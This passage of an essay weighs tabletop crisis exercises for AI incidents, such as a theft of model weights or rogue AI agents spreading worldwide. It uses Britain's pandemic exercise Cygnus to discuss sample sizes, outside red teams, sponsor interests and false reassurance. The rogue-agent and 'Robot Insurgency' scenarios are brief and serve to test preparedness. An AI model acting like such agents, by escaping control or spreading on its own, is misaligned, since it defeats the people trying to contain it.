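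To find out whether training improves performance, organisers would need to compare many teams. Suppose half of untrained teams report a theft of model weights to the government within 12 hours, and training raises this to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, organisers would need about 39 teams in each group, or 78 runs to answer one question. RAND completed 52 runs in about a year, so such a study seems feasible, but it would have to use a single scenario. Organisers could use fewer teams if they recorded how long each team took to report, since this gives more information than whether the team met a deadline.

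Repeated runs are more useful if the organisers also vary the conditions. They could make the alert clear for half the teams and ambiguous for the rest, and put a company representative in the room with half of each group. With five teams on each of these four versions, the organisers could use the same 20 runs to compare ten teams that had a representative with ten that did not, and ten that got a clear alert with ten that got an ambiguous one. They could also see whether a company's presence helps mostly when the alert is ambiguous, though with only five teams per version they would detect only a large effect.

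### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism is that players accept the designer's premises. Cygnus began in week seven of a pandemic, so its players studied how to cope with a virus that had already spread and couldn't test whether early containment would fail. An AI exercise that begins after rogue agents have spread around the world will have the same problem.

Defenders of exercises can reply that every plan rests on assumptions, and that a scenario at least states them openly. Players can also find real faults through a doubtful scenario, such as the shortage of social care, which existed whatever virus arrived. Hallett proposes a partial remedy, a "red team" of outside experts who challenge the exercise plan and ask "what if" questions. For an AI exercise, such a team might ask why the scenario assumes that the developer has noticed the theft, or that the attacker is a person.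 The remedy depends on organisers being willing to change a scenario they have spent months on.

Another criticism is that a few sessions with hand-picked players prove little. There is a simple way to see how little. If something happens in every run, the lowest share of similar groups in which it would plausibly happen, at 95% confidence, is:

lowest plausible share = 0.05^(1 ÷ number of runs)

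A reaction shared by all four groups in Robot Insurgency might occur in as few as 47% of similar groups. With ten runs, the figure rises to 74%. Both figures assume that the organisers chose the groups at random from the officials who would serve in a real crisis, which they almost never do.

The calculation matters for claims about how often people would do something, such as escalate an incident, but much less for gaps in a plan. If a duty officer discovers during one exercise that nobody has a night-time number for the developer, no further runs are needed to prove it. Many of the findings from Cygnus were of this kind. In an after-action report, "we had no plan for this" is therefore more reliable than "most players would shut down the model".

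Sponsors also have interests. An agency may want an exercise to justify a larger budget, a security company may want customers, and a developer may want to look responsible. But a government agency ran Cygnus for a government department and still concluded that the country wasn't ready. The department's interests may have had more effect afterwards, when its officials could decide what to share and which actions to fund. Publishing the scenario, the list of players and the state of each recommendation would help outsiders judge for themselves. The risk of revealing weaknesses to attackers is a good reason to withhold a particular flaw in a hospital's software, but it doesn't explain why the councils that run social care weren't told that there was too little of it.

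A more worrying criticism is that an exercise can leave people feeling safer than they are. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told Hallett's inquiry that he had found it "reassuring" to learn about Cygnus and the board that was dealing with its lessons. Cygnus had found that Britain wasn't ready, but the existence of the board reassured him. The board then stopped meeting for a year. A monthly list of the 22 lessons, with the unfinished ones at the top, would have given a minister less reason to feel reassured.

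Rehearsing a single scenario may make this worse, because a team that has practised for one kind of emergency may treat the next as if it were the same kind. But some preparation also helps in emergencies it wasn't meant for. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told Hallett that preparing to leave the European Union without a deal had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, stockpiled critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. Dowden had reason to praise this work because he had helped to oversee it, and it had taken staff away from the pandemic board. Even so, extra staff and medicines are useful in many kinds of emergency, unlike a plan for distributing flu drugs.
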